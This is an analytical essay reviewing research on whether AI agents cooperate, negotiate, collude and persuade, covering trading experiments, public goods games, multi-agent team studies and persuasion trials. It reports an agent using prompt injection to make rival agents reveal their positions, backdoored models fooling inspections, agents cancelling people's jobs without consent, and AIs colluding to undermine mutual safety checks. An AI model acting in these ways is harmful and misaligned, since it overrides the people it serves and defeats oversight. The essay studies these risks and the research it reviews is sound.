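In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. The agents interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated without consulting them again. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Even so, most participants were satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

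Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the $20 average price. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

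The buyer paid the extra $27, so it added nothing to the joint gain. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, which might mean the stronger model found trades the weaker one missed. But some of those deals may have come at the expense of people with Haiku. Anthropic did not compare the market with one in which people traded for themselves, so the experiment can't show how much the agents added overall.

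People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with the stronger model did. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

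Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar gap in simulated haggling over electronics, vehicles and property. Against a strong buyer, weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less than a strong seller did. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more. Some agents also broke their instructions, and one small model exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases. The two sides bargained only over price, so these results show which side got the better deal, not whether AI can increase the combined value to both.

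This complicates Forethought's argument that a country can benefit when its rival also has good negotiating tools. Both may do better than they would with no deal, but the country with the better tool may take most of the gain without the other realising it. A government that suspected this would have good reason to keep its AI out of negotiations until the AI had caught up.

### Hostile parties and broken promises

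The Habermas Machine depends on people taking part in good faith, and it does not check facts. The peacebuilders wanted to find common ground, and the employees in Anthropic's market were colleagues trading cheap goods. The MIT tournament came closer to hostile bargaining, because designers could attack one another's agents. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages, and these made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. In a negotiation between governments, such an attack could expose a country's negotiating limits or military plans.

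Even the advantage of warmth may not carry over to very unequal conflicts. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's organisers, who thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. That side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. None of these trials involved a labour dispute, a bill in a legislature or the verification of a treaty.

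These studies also provide very little evidence about whether people would keep their agreements. In the chip game, the software carried out each trade immediately, so nobody could break a promise. The Habermas Machine's participants endorsed statements that did not require them to do anything, and the peacebuilders, in their statements to world leaders, asked other people to act. The employees did hand over their belongings, but they had to face one another at work afterwards, and few would risk their reputation to keep a $12 item.

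Researchers could test this more directly by making it profitable to break a deal. For example, a seller might agree on Monday to hand over a bicycle on Friday for $65, then be offered $90 on Thursday. Some sellers would have made an ordinary promise, while others would have left a $30 deposit with an AI arbiter. If the sellers who left deposits kept their word much more often, that would be some evidence that AI can help people commit to a deal as well as find one, at least when the stakes are small.

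## Will cooperative skill arrive by itself as AI improves?

The case for investing early in cooperative skill would be much weaker if AI were going to become excellent at cooperation anyway. Dafoe calls the strongest version of this forecast the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, AI's cooperative skill will grow almost without limit as it approaches AGI, until AGIs can solve the global coordination problems that people have failed to solve. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that if this is true, people can concentrate on making AI safe and aligned and leave those problems to AGI.

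The by-product view could be right even if AI leaves many global problems unsolved. It requires only that AI become cooperative enough, soon enough, that extra investment in cooperative skill would add little.

### Reasons to expect it

Companies will want cooperative agents, because an agent that can't work with others is bad at its job. Wiblin put this argument to Dafoe and added that a very capable AI should be able to work out how to avoid conflict, as thoughtful people do. But commercial demand will probably produce some kinds of cooperative skill faster than others. A retailer will pay for an agent that negotiates good terms with suppliers, and courts can enforce the contract. Few customers need an agent that can get two nuclear powers to agree on inspections, and there are few past cases to train it on.

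AIs also have some advantages over people as negotiators. Wiblin pointed out that they can exchange far more words than humans would think worth the effort. Two trade delegations might discuss a few dozen packages of concessions in a week, while their AIs could compare thousands. A developer can also copy a model, test how the copies respond to a certain kind of bargain, and show the results to the other side, which could judge a human negotiator only by past behavior.

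Christiano holds a qualified version of the by-product view. In online discussions, he has said he expects AIs to begin with familiar arrangements, such as contracts, company boards and votes, and to make most of the improvements to them. But he thinks people could get the benefits much earlier by doing some of that work themselves. Getting them earlier might be critically important if AI causes chaos before it becomes much better than people at designing cooperative arrangements. Dafoe makes a similar argument.

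Christiano differs from Dafoe more on what to fund. He thinks coordination among reasonably well-aligned AIs will be very similar to coordination among people, so he generally prefers research on existing institutions to training many agents together in simulations.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed how trustworthy superhuman AI advisers could transform government, and how credible ones could have helped the world avoid COVID-19. Trust is also central to the plan that Dafoe credits to Shulman, in which two rivals hand power to a third AI that their own AIs have built and checked together.

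The rivals would no longer have to trust each other, but each would have to trust its own AI to find any fault the other's AI had tried to hide. This might work well between equals. But if one side's AI were much more capable, the weaker side could not safely assume there was no fault just because its own AI had found none. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

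### Dafoe's doubts

Dafoe thinks most people expect AIs to cooperate better than humans do, and he offers several reasons to question this. People share a biology and much of their culture, so they can often tell what others want. Democracies can also read each other's newspapers. An AI might have goals that no person has ever had, and might be very hard for other AIs to understand.

He also noted that most people value each extra gain less than the one before, so they avoid all-or-nothing gambles. An AI might not value gains this way. Suppose two parties can either split 100 or fight for all of it, and a fight gives each an even chance of winning but reduces the prize to 90. If both value every unit equally, the fight is worth 45 to each, so a deal must give each side between 45 and 55. If both are cautious, with satisfaction that rises with the square root of what they get, each would prefer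 a certain 23 to the fight. They could then accept any split from about 23–77 to 77–23, so they can misjudge each other badly and still reach a deal.

An agent that faithfully represents a cautious person should be cautious too, so this objection applies mainly to AIs with goals of their own or to agents that haven't learned how their owners feel about risk.

Two AIs could in principle settle their doubts by reading each other's internal computations, but Dafoe asked why a bargainer would allow this. The other side might discover the worst offer it would accept. Backdoors could also make the inspection misleading, and they weaken the argument from copies. A model might comply with 10,000 simulated treaties even though its makers trained it to break a treaty when given a phrase that appears in none of them.

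Identical copies can also fail to coordinate because they all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents, each of which could request service A, request service B or wait. A group completed all eight possible jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. If all nine reason identically and choose A, B goes unused. With two of the models, giving each agent a different number, rather than giving all nine the same one, helped them avoid all making the same choice. Groups with different numbers did markedly better, even though nearly the same proportion of agents chose each service overall.

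### Do smarter models share less?

Early experiments seemed to support the view that cooperative skill comes as a by-product of general improvement. In GovSim (2024), language models managed a shared resource that they could use up. According to a summary in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the smaller models consistently exhausted it despite good intentions. In 2025, however, two research groups reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often cooperated less than ordinary ones.

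*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common project, which doubles them and divides them equally among all four. If everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200 points. But a player gets back only 50 points from its own contribution, so it earns 50 more by keeping its 100, whatever the others do.

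OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while the company's reasoning model o1 contributed in only 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its reasoning version in two. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little, contributing in 99 trials without reasoning and 93 with it. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent.

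These results are evidence about o1's disposition to cooperate, and they don't show that it was less skilled at cooperation. The players chose once, at the same time and without talking, so they could not negotiate and had no reputation to protect. Li and Shirado did not tell the models whether to maximise their own points or the group's, so the results depend on how each model interpreted its aim, and an owner who wanted to win points would have preferred o1.

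Li and Shirado also had groups play ten rounds. Repetition gives even selfish players a reason to contribute, because the others can respond to what they do. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. This looks more like a lack of skill, since the o1 agents made themselves worse off. But Li and Shirado did not tell the agents at the start that the game would repeat, so the agents had to discover this themselves. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, though it also began to contribute more often.

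Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven agents play for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent could contribute up to 20 tokens, and the game increased the contributions by 60 per cent before sharing them out. Agents could also join an institution whose members rewarded and punished one another. A punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three. Each agent would get 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed all 20, and 40 if nobody contributed.

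GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens on average and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, while people in a similar experiment contributed 18.3. However, another reasoning model, o3-mini, increased its average contribution from 9.3 tokens to 12.6 when the researchers raised its reasoning time from the lowest setting to the highest.

o3-mini's earnings still fell. At the highest setting, it contributed nearly as much as GPT-4o but earned 37 tokens a round, compared with GPT-4o's 48. Its agents would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed, and their contributions of 12.6 tokens should have raised that to about 47.5. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game, so the agents must have lost the difference by punishing one another. GPT-4o used almost no punishment and kept nearly all of its gains. Counting contributions alone would make the two models look about equally cooperative.

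### Selfishness or lack of skill?

A better way to test skill is to change the rules so that the agent gains more by cooperating than by defecting, and see whether its behaviour changes. A merely generous agent will cooperate under either set of rules, while a skilled, self-interested agent will switch from defecting to cooperating.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test. It told six models to maximise their own points in four games, first without and then with arrangements that can make cooperation profitable. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

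One arrangement is to repeat the game, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, for an average of five rounds. If the other player cooperates until betrayed and then never again, an agent can expect 10 points if it always cooperates but only 7 if it betrays immediately (3 in the first round and 4 over the rest).

Another option is a mediator that follows a published plan. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both hand over their decision, and betray for a player who hands over alone. Handing over is then never worse than betraying, and it earns an extra point if the other player also hands over. Players can also sign a contract. If anyone who betrays must give the other player 2 points, each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. The agents had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

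The table shows each model's average earnings across the four games, on a scale where zero is what it would earn if everyone defected and 100 per cent is what it would earn if everyone cooperated.

| Model | No arrangement | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 58% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 86% | 56% |
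| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 9% | 63% | 87% | 106% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 13% | 65% | 85% | 114% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 70% | 80% |

Without any arrangement, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost never did. But GPT-4o did worst under all three arrangements in the table. It sometimes recognised that handing its decision to the mediator was best, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The newer models' defection in the original games was therefore mostly a response to the payoffs, and they were much better at cooperating when that gave them a higher payoff. This is some of the best evidence for the by-product view. Reasoning also made little difference to Gemini, so the 2025 results may have reflected how developers trained particular models.

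The contract scores reflect more than cooperation. A model can earn more than 100 per cent if others pay it or if it betrays players who cooperate, and Claude scored low partly because it was too generous. The averages measure the joint gain better, because they count what a model's partners lose as well as what it gains.

Tewolde and colleagues also found gaps in skill. In another arrangement, players met a new partner each round and could see how that partner had behaved before. Cooperation can be rational here too, but the models achieved only 32 per cent of the possible gain. When they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, they achieved 23 per cent, although the difference could be due to chance. The models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. In the stag hunt, where nobody gains by betraying a partner who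 hunts the stag, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

The researchers then simulated a market in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. The average gain rose to at least 99 per cent with repetition, mediators or contracts, but fell to 2 per cent when there was no such arrangement. Commercial pressure may therefore make AI very cooperative where good rules already exist, but even less cooperative where they don't.

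The mediator in this experiment is a very simple version of Shulman's third AI. The agents helped design it and chose to let it decide for them, which is encouraging. But they could assume that it would follow its published plan. Two rival governments would have to verify this, and Dafoe doubts whether they could.

### Agents on the same side

When agents share a goal, their failures are harder to blame on the payoffs, because no agent gains by betraying the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

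The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and kept the average cost of care to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would average $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which one to give up.

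More capable models did not consistently make safer teams. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

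A team that misses more cases usually saves more money, so the gap is partly due to teams striking a different balance between the two goals. Judging by the agents' records, though, nobody seems to have chosen that balance deliberately. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the whole program, and less likely to try to fix harm when they noticed it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these differences, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

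In many real settings, agents will work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. It compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 64 per cent of the best possible total. A team reached 30 per cent when its members could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they could not. Many agents in large teams never acted. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

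GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high joint score can come from agents overriding people instead of reaching agreement with them.

Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the routine patients they displaced. The table shows how often the agents managed both when the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls.

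| Model | Single coordinator | Team with messages | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 8.4 |

GPT-5.6-sol was the best coordinator, but its score dropped the most when it worked as a team. The drop shrank to 4 points when each patient gave all the facts in one call, so most of it came from difficulty combining information held by different agents.

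Fast communication did not solve the problem. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams did better with only shared notes and a calendar (81 per cent) than when they could also send messages (70 per cent). In a third setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. Almost every user's special request reached the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and most then succeeded.

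Simple instructions also improved the results of the clinic teams. The researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the 84 per cent that the coordinator had achieved without those instructions. The agents could do the job, but they did not recognise by themselves what the situation required.

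These comparisons put the teams at a disadvantage, because a coordinator sees every request while each team member starts with only part of the information. Human teams lose some performance for the same reason, and neither experiment measured how much. AI agents can also cooperate on a very large scale when they share a clear goal. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

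### How much of the forecast holds up?

Cooperative skill seems to improve with general ability, though unevenly. One measure is how much of a coordinator's performance a team keeps. With the shared computing budget, Opus 5 teams kept 47 per cent and Sonnet 5 teams 38 per cent. In the clinic scenarios in the table, the figures were 83 and 75 per cent. If the by-product view is right, newer models should bring these figures close to 100 per cent without special instructions, but the sepsis results are a reason not to assume that they will.

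The by-product view is most convincing inside organisations. A company that loses money because its agents ignore their messages will soon notice and fix the problem, and the remedies so far have been cheap. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that a team leader is not always available in unplanned encounters between agents. Nobody can appoint one for two rival governments either. The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis requires AI to create trusted arrangements where none exist, but in these experiments the researchers supplied the rules that made cooperation work. AGI might still manage it, but current models give little reason to count on that.

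Even if cooperative skill is sure to arrive, it matters when. Dafoe gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped to develop the method, which later made chatbots much more useful. Dafoe suggested that without those researchers, the market might have produced it anyway, perhaps two years later. Getting cooperative skill two years sooner would matter little in a calm period, but it would be enough to close the gap in the earlier example, where a weapon arrives before the AI that can check for it.

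## When does social skill in AI do harm?

Developing cooperative skill sooner helps only if the skill does more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits the agents who take part, but not necessarily anyone else. Dafoe and colleagues list three dangers. Agents that cooperate well may harm those outside the group. While learning to cooperate, they may also learn to coerce others through threats or force. And because cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry, developers may not be able to build cooperative skills without also building harmful ones.

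### Cooperation at other people's expense

Schools forbid students to cooperate in exams, and competition law forbids companies to agree on prices. Wiblin remarked to Dafoe that the Mafia is powerful because its members have found ways to keep agreements without courts. Dafoe and colleagues give another example, online black markets, where cryptocurrencies and reputation systems help criminals cooperate.

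To see how large the harm to outsiders can be, suppose that two companies sell identical digital maps, which cost nothing to copy. If they sell *Q* copies a day between them, the price is 100 − *Q* euros. A company whose rival sells *q* copies earns most by selling (100 − *q*)/2, so when each sells an average of 33.3 a day, neither can earn more by changing its sales alone. The price is then €33.33, and the companies earn €2,222 a day together. Buyers gain the difference between what a map is worth to them and what they pay, which also totals €2,222 a day.

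If the companies collude, they sell only 50 copies between them, at €50 each. They now earn €2,500, but the buyers' gain falls to €1,250. Buyers lose €3.50 for every extra euro the companies earn.

Buyers have some protection, because the colluding companies also face a commitment problem. Each is supposed to sell 25 copies and earn €1,250. A company that secretly sells 37.5 instead earns €1,406, so both are tempted to cheat. An AI that is good at solving commitment problems could remove this temptation. The automated deposit that might hold two AI developers to a safety test would work here too, if a company lost €160 for each day it exceeded its quota. Because the contract would be automated, it would work even though no court would enforce it. Dafoe and colleagues also cite economists and legal scholars who argue that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even without explicit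 communication.

People could end up in the buyers' position if AIs became much better at cooperating with one another than with humans. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe warned that AIs might deal with one another at machine speed and in their own vocabulary, leaving people behind as trading partners and decision-makers. Collusion would also weaken safety schemes in which AIs check one another. Dafoe thinks this is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of research on cooperative AI.

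People could lose work to AIs even if the AIs don't collude. Suppose a company needs a part designed. A human-run studio would charge €900 and an AI-run studio €950, but agreeing on terms with the human studio takes two days of meetings that cost the company €100, while agreeing with the AI costs almost nothing. The company saves about €50 by choosing the AI, and the human studio loses the job even though it charges less. With an AI delegate to negotiate for it, the human studio might have won. This is a reason for AI that helps people bargain to come before AI that bargains with other AIs, or at least at the same time.

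The evidence that AIs also favour one another for reasons other than speed is mixed. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that language models conformed to a majority 13.3 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4 per cent when they knew that its members were AIs and the other group was human. The effect is much smaller than in people, whose conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent in a classic experiment on group loyalty. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, 2026) found that eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the models saw how well each had performed and had to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had done worse.

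### From promises to threats

Several cooperative skills also help an agent coerce or deceive. Knowing what the other side most wants to avoid makes it easier to coerce them, and the ability to bind itself to a promise also lets an agent bind itself to a threat. Learning to recognise honest messages and to sound honest is useful to negotiators, but also to liars, including an AI that wants to mislead the people who review its work.

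Suppose the only ferry company serving an island tells the shops there that it will cancel a sailing unless they pay a €30,000 surcharge. Cancelling would cost the shops €50,000 and the company €10,000. The shops can safely refuse, because the company would then lose money by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. But if the company hands the decision to an AI agent that nobody can overrule and that will automatically cancel if the shops refuse, they do better to pay. The commitment moves €30,000 from the shops to the company and creates nothing. The company could have used the same agent to make a valuable promise, such as guaranteeing winter sailings to shops that paid in advance.

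Governments have considered much more dangerous versions, and the Soviet Union deployed an automated nuclear launch system during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that such systems can make explicit nuclear threats more credible, because carrying out the threat no longer depends on a leader's willingness. Their survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public supported this, but only in limited circumstances.

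Developers can't solve the problem by removing every coercive ability from an AI, because cooperation often needs some coercion, and an AI that could never punish anyone would be easy to exploit. A contract, for example, is worth signing partly because courts will punish whoever breaks it. Dafoe and colleagues also mention parents who physically stop a child from running into the road, and states that keep a monopoly on violence.

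Rivalry is just as hard to remove. Competition between groups has driven much of the growth of cooperation within them, in biology and in human history, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest that it may be a good way to train AI. For instance, two teams of agents might compete for delivery contracts, with the better-coordinated team winning. But its members might learn to mislead the other team as well as help one another. If developers instead trained the agents to avoid rivalry altogether, the agents might readily agree to collude, like the map sellers.

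### Is more cooperative skill better on balance?

Dafoe and colleagues don't think these dangers outweigh the benefits. Their "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" is that large increases in cooperative skill usually make the world better off overall if many different parties share in them. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he thinks it is probably true. The hypothesis has two theoretical supports and one historical one.

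One argument that better cooperation does more good than harm is that cooperation always benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. If everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct gains should often exceed the harm in total. Dafoe compared this to trade, where a former supplier can lose its business but nearly everyone benefits in the long run.

A side effect can still be larger than the direct effect, as it was for the map buyers. The argument depends on the word "broad", as the same example shows. Suppose the buyers also had AI delegates and could bargain as a group. They could offer the companies a flat €2,500 a day for as many maps as they wanted. The buyers would take 100 copies, worth €5,000 to them in total, and each side would gain €278 compared with ordinary competition.

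| Arrangement | Companies | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | €2,222 | €2,222 | €4,444 |
| Collusion | €2,500 | €1,250 | €3,750 |
| Deal with buyers, if the alternative is competition | €2,500 | €2,500 | €5,000 |
| Deal with buyers, if the alternative is collusion | €3,125 | €1,875 | €5,000 |

The last two rows assume that the two sides split the extra gain from a deal equally. If the companies have already learned to collude, they would get €2,500 without a deal, and the buyers only €1,250. With a deal, the buyers then get €1,875, less than they had under competition, even though everyone is now cooperating and the total is as large as it can be. So it matters who becomes more socially skilled first, because the last to improve can end up worse off than before anyone did, even if everyone eventually improves.

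Some of those affected by an agreement can never take part in negotiating it. Wiblin gave the example of factory farming. Better cooperation has made people richer, but some argue that farmed animals suffer so much that total wellbeing has fallen during the industrial era. Wiblin considered this an abnormal case because pigs and cows can't make agreements. Dafoe agreed that it illustrates the harm of exclusion and suggested that it may be a warning for humans.

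People are in a much stronger position than pigs because they own property, write laws and can sign contracts. These advantages would protect them even from AIs that were far better negotiators, as long as the AIs had to respect the laws and needed something that people controlled. But the hypothesis gives little reason to expect good outcomes for animals, future generations, or anyone else without a representative in the negotiation. What happens to them depends on whether the parties to a deal care about them, and cooperative skill doesn't make the parties care.

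Another supporting argument is that coercive skills tend to cancel out while cooperative skills add up. Two chess players who both take lessons gain little advantage over each other, but two negotiators who both take lessons may find better deals. Dafoe and colleagues argue that even destructive abilities often cancel, because each side deters the other, and point out that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards one another.

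In the ferry example, improving both sides' ability to commit can make things worse. Suppose the shops protect themselves with an automated rule that they will never pay a surcharge. If the company sees the rule in time, it won't make the threat. But if both sides set up their systems before learning about the other's, the agent cancels the sailing and they lose €60,000 between them. Nuclear deterrence carries the same kind of risk, and a few decades without nuclear war are limited evidence that it will keep working.

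Historically, larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller, more parasitic ones. Single cells combined into animals, and tribes into cities, states and a global economy. From this, Dafoe and colleagues infer that better cooperation will probably favour large, inclusive arrangements over narrow ones.

Large groups displaced small ones, but that doesn't mean their members were better off. Dafoe himself noted that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Farming societies could support more people and organise them on a larger scale, but many of those people lived worse than hunter-gatherers, with more inequality and war. The trend may have been beneficial in the end, but a similar period of decline with AI would do serious harm, even if it were far shorter. History is stronger evidence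 that good cooperators will win than that everyone will benefit.

### How persuasive is AI?

Gains in coercive and manipulative skill are least likely to cancel out when only one side is improving. AI models change every few months, while people are about as easy to persuade as before. Persuasion isn't necessarily harmful, but researchers have measured it on people more carefully than any other social skill in AI.

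*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

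The human persuaders included roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
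|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a professional fundraising company increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

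Much of the AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its messages. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

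This is a problem for the technical-first view. If an AI persuades people mainly by giving them many facts, one that knew a lot about the world but little about psychology might still be very persuasive. The experiments can't settle this, because all the models had learned from human writing and may have used some understanding of their audience to choose facts. But the results suggest that keeping an AI ignorant of people would reduce its persuasiveness less than one might expect, and that limiting the length and speed of its messages might do more.

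Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had lied. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

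Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation of about 14 minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested an AI that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group had a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

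Eight weeks of stealth changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, an estimate compatible with no change, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the stealth effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Forty per cent of the stealth group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people whose chatbot did argue with them still moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. The stealth group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using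 it.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches many people. Suppose a state has a million voters and these estimates carry over to a real vote. If a campaign persuades 20,000 of them to have an open conversation, it changes about 4,200 votes. If 300,000 use a chatbot that quietly favors one side, it changes about 3,000, although the estimate is uncertain and the gain could be anywhere from zero to about 11,000. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might have a larger effect.

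Two rival campaigns with equally good AI might cancel out each other's effect on the result, as the hypothesis predicts, but voters could still believe false claims from both. Hackenburg and colleagues add that model developers would gain influence even if every campaign had equal access, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer organisations, so wider access might spread power as well as concentrate it.

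### Can developers favour the safer skills?

Developers could try to choose which social skills to improve, instead of choosing between more social skill and less. Clifton and Martin (2022), in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, argued that the Cooperative AI Foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably increase welfare and avoid those that are just as useful for manipulation or coercion. The foundation has adopted this policy, which applies Bostrom's idea about the order in which technologies are developed to the parts of a single ability.

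One of the candidates Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested is skill at using cheap talk, which means messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody. They reason that an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. This works if the agent can tell when it is being misled, but Hackenburg and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't. Better cheap talk may therefore be fairly safe between two capable AIs but much less safe between an AI and a person.

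Multilateral commitments, which bind several parties at once, look more promising. The ferry company can make its threat alone, but a contract needs the shops' consent, and they would not normally agree to be threatened. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that players in the prisoner's dilemma still won't reach cooperation when each can commit to payments alone, so later researchers have studied contracts that take effect only if the players accept them. But consent protects only those who sign. A price-fixing agreement is also a multilateral commitment, and it harms buyers who never agreed to it.

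A trusted mediator could do more for outsiders, since it could refuse to arrange deals that harm them. An AI mediator that the map companies consulted might estimate the buyers' losses and decline to set quotas. However, the companies could build a mediator that doesn't refuse harmful deals, and a neutral party they both trust would help them run a cartel. Mediators are safer than general negotiating skill only if somebody represents outsiders when the mediators' rules are written, or if the law holds their operators responsible for the deals.

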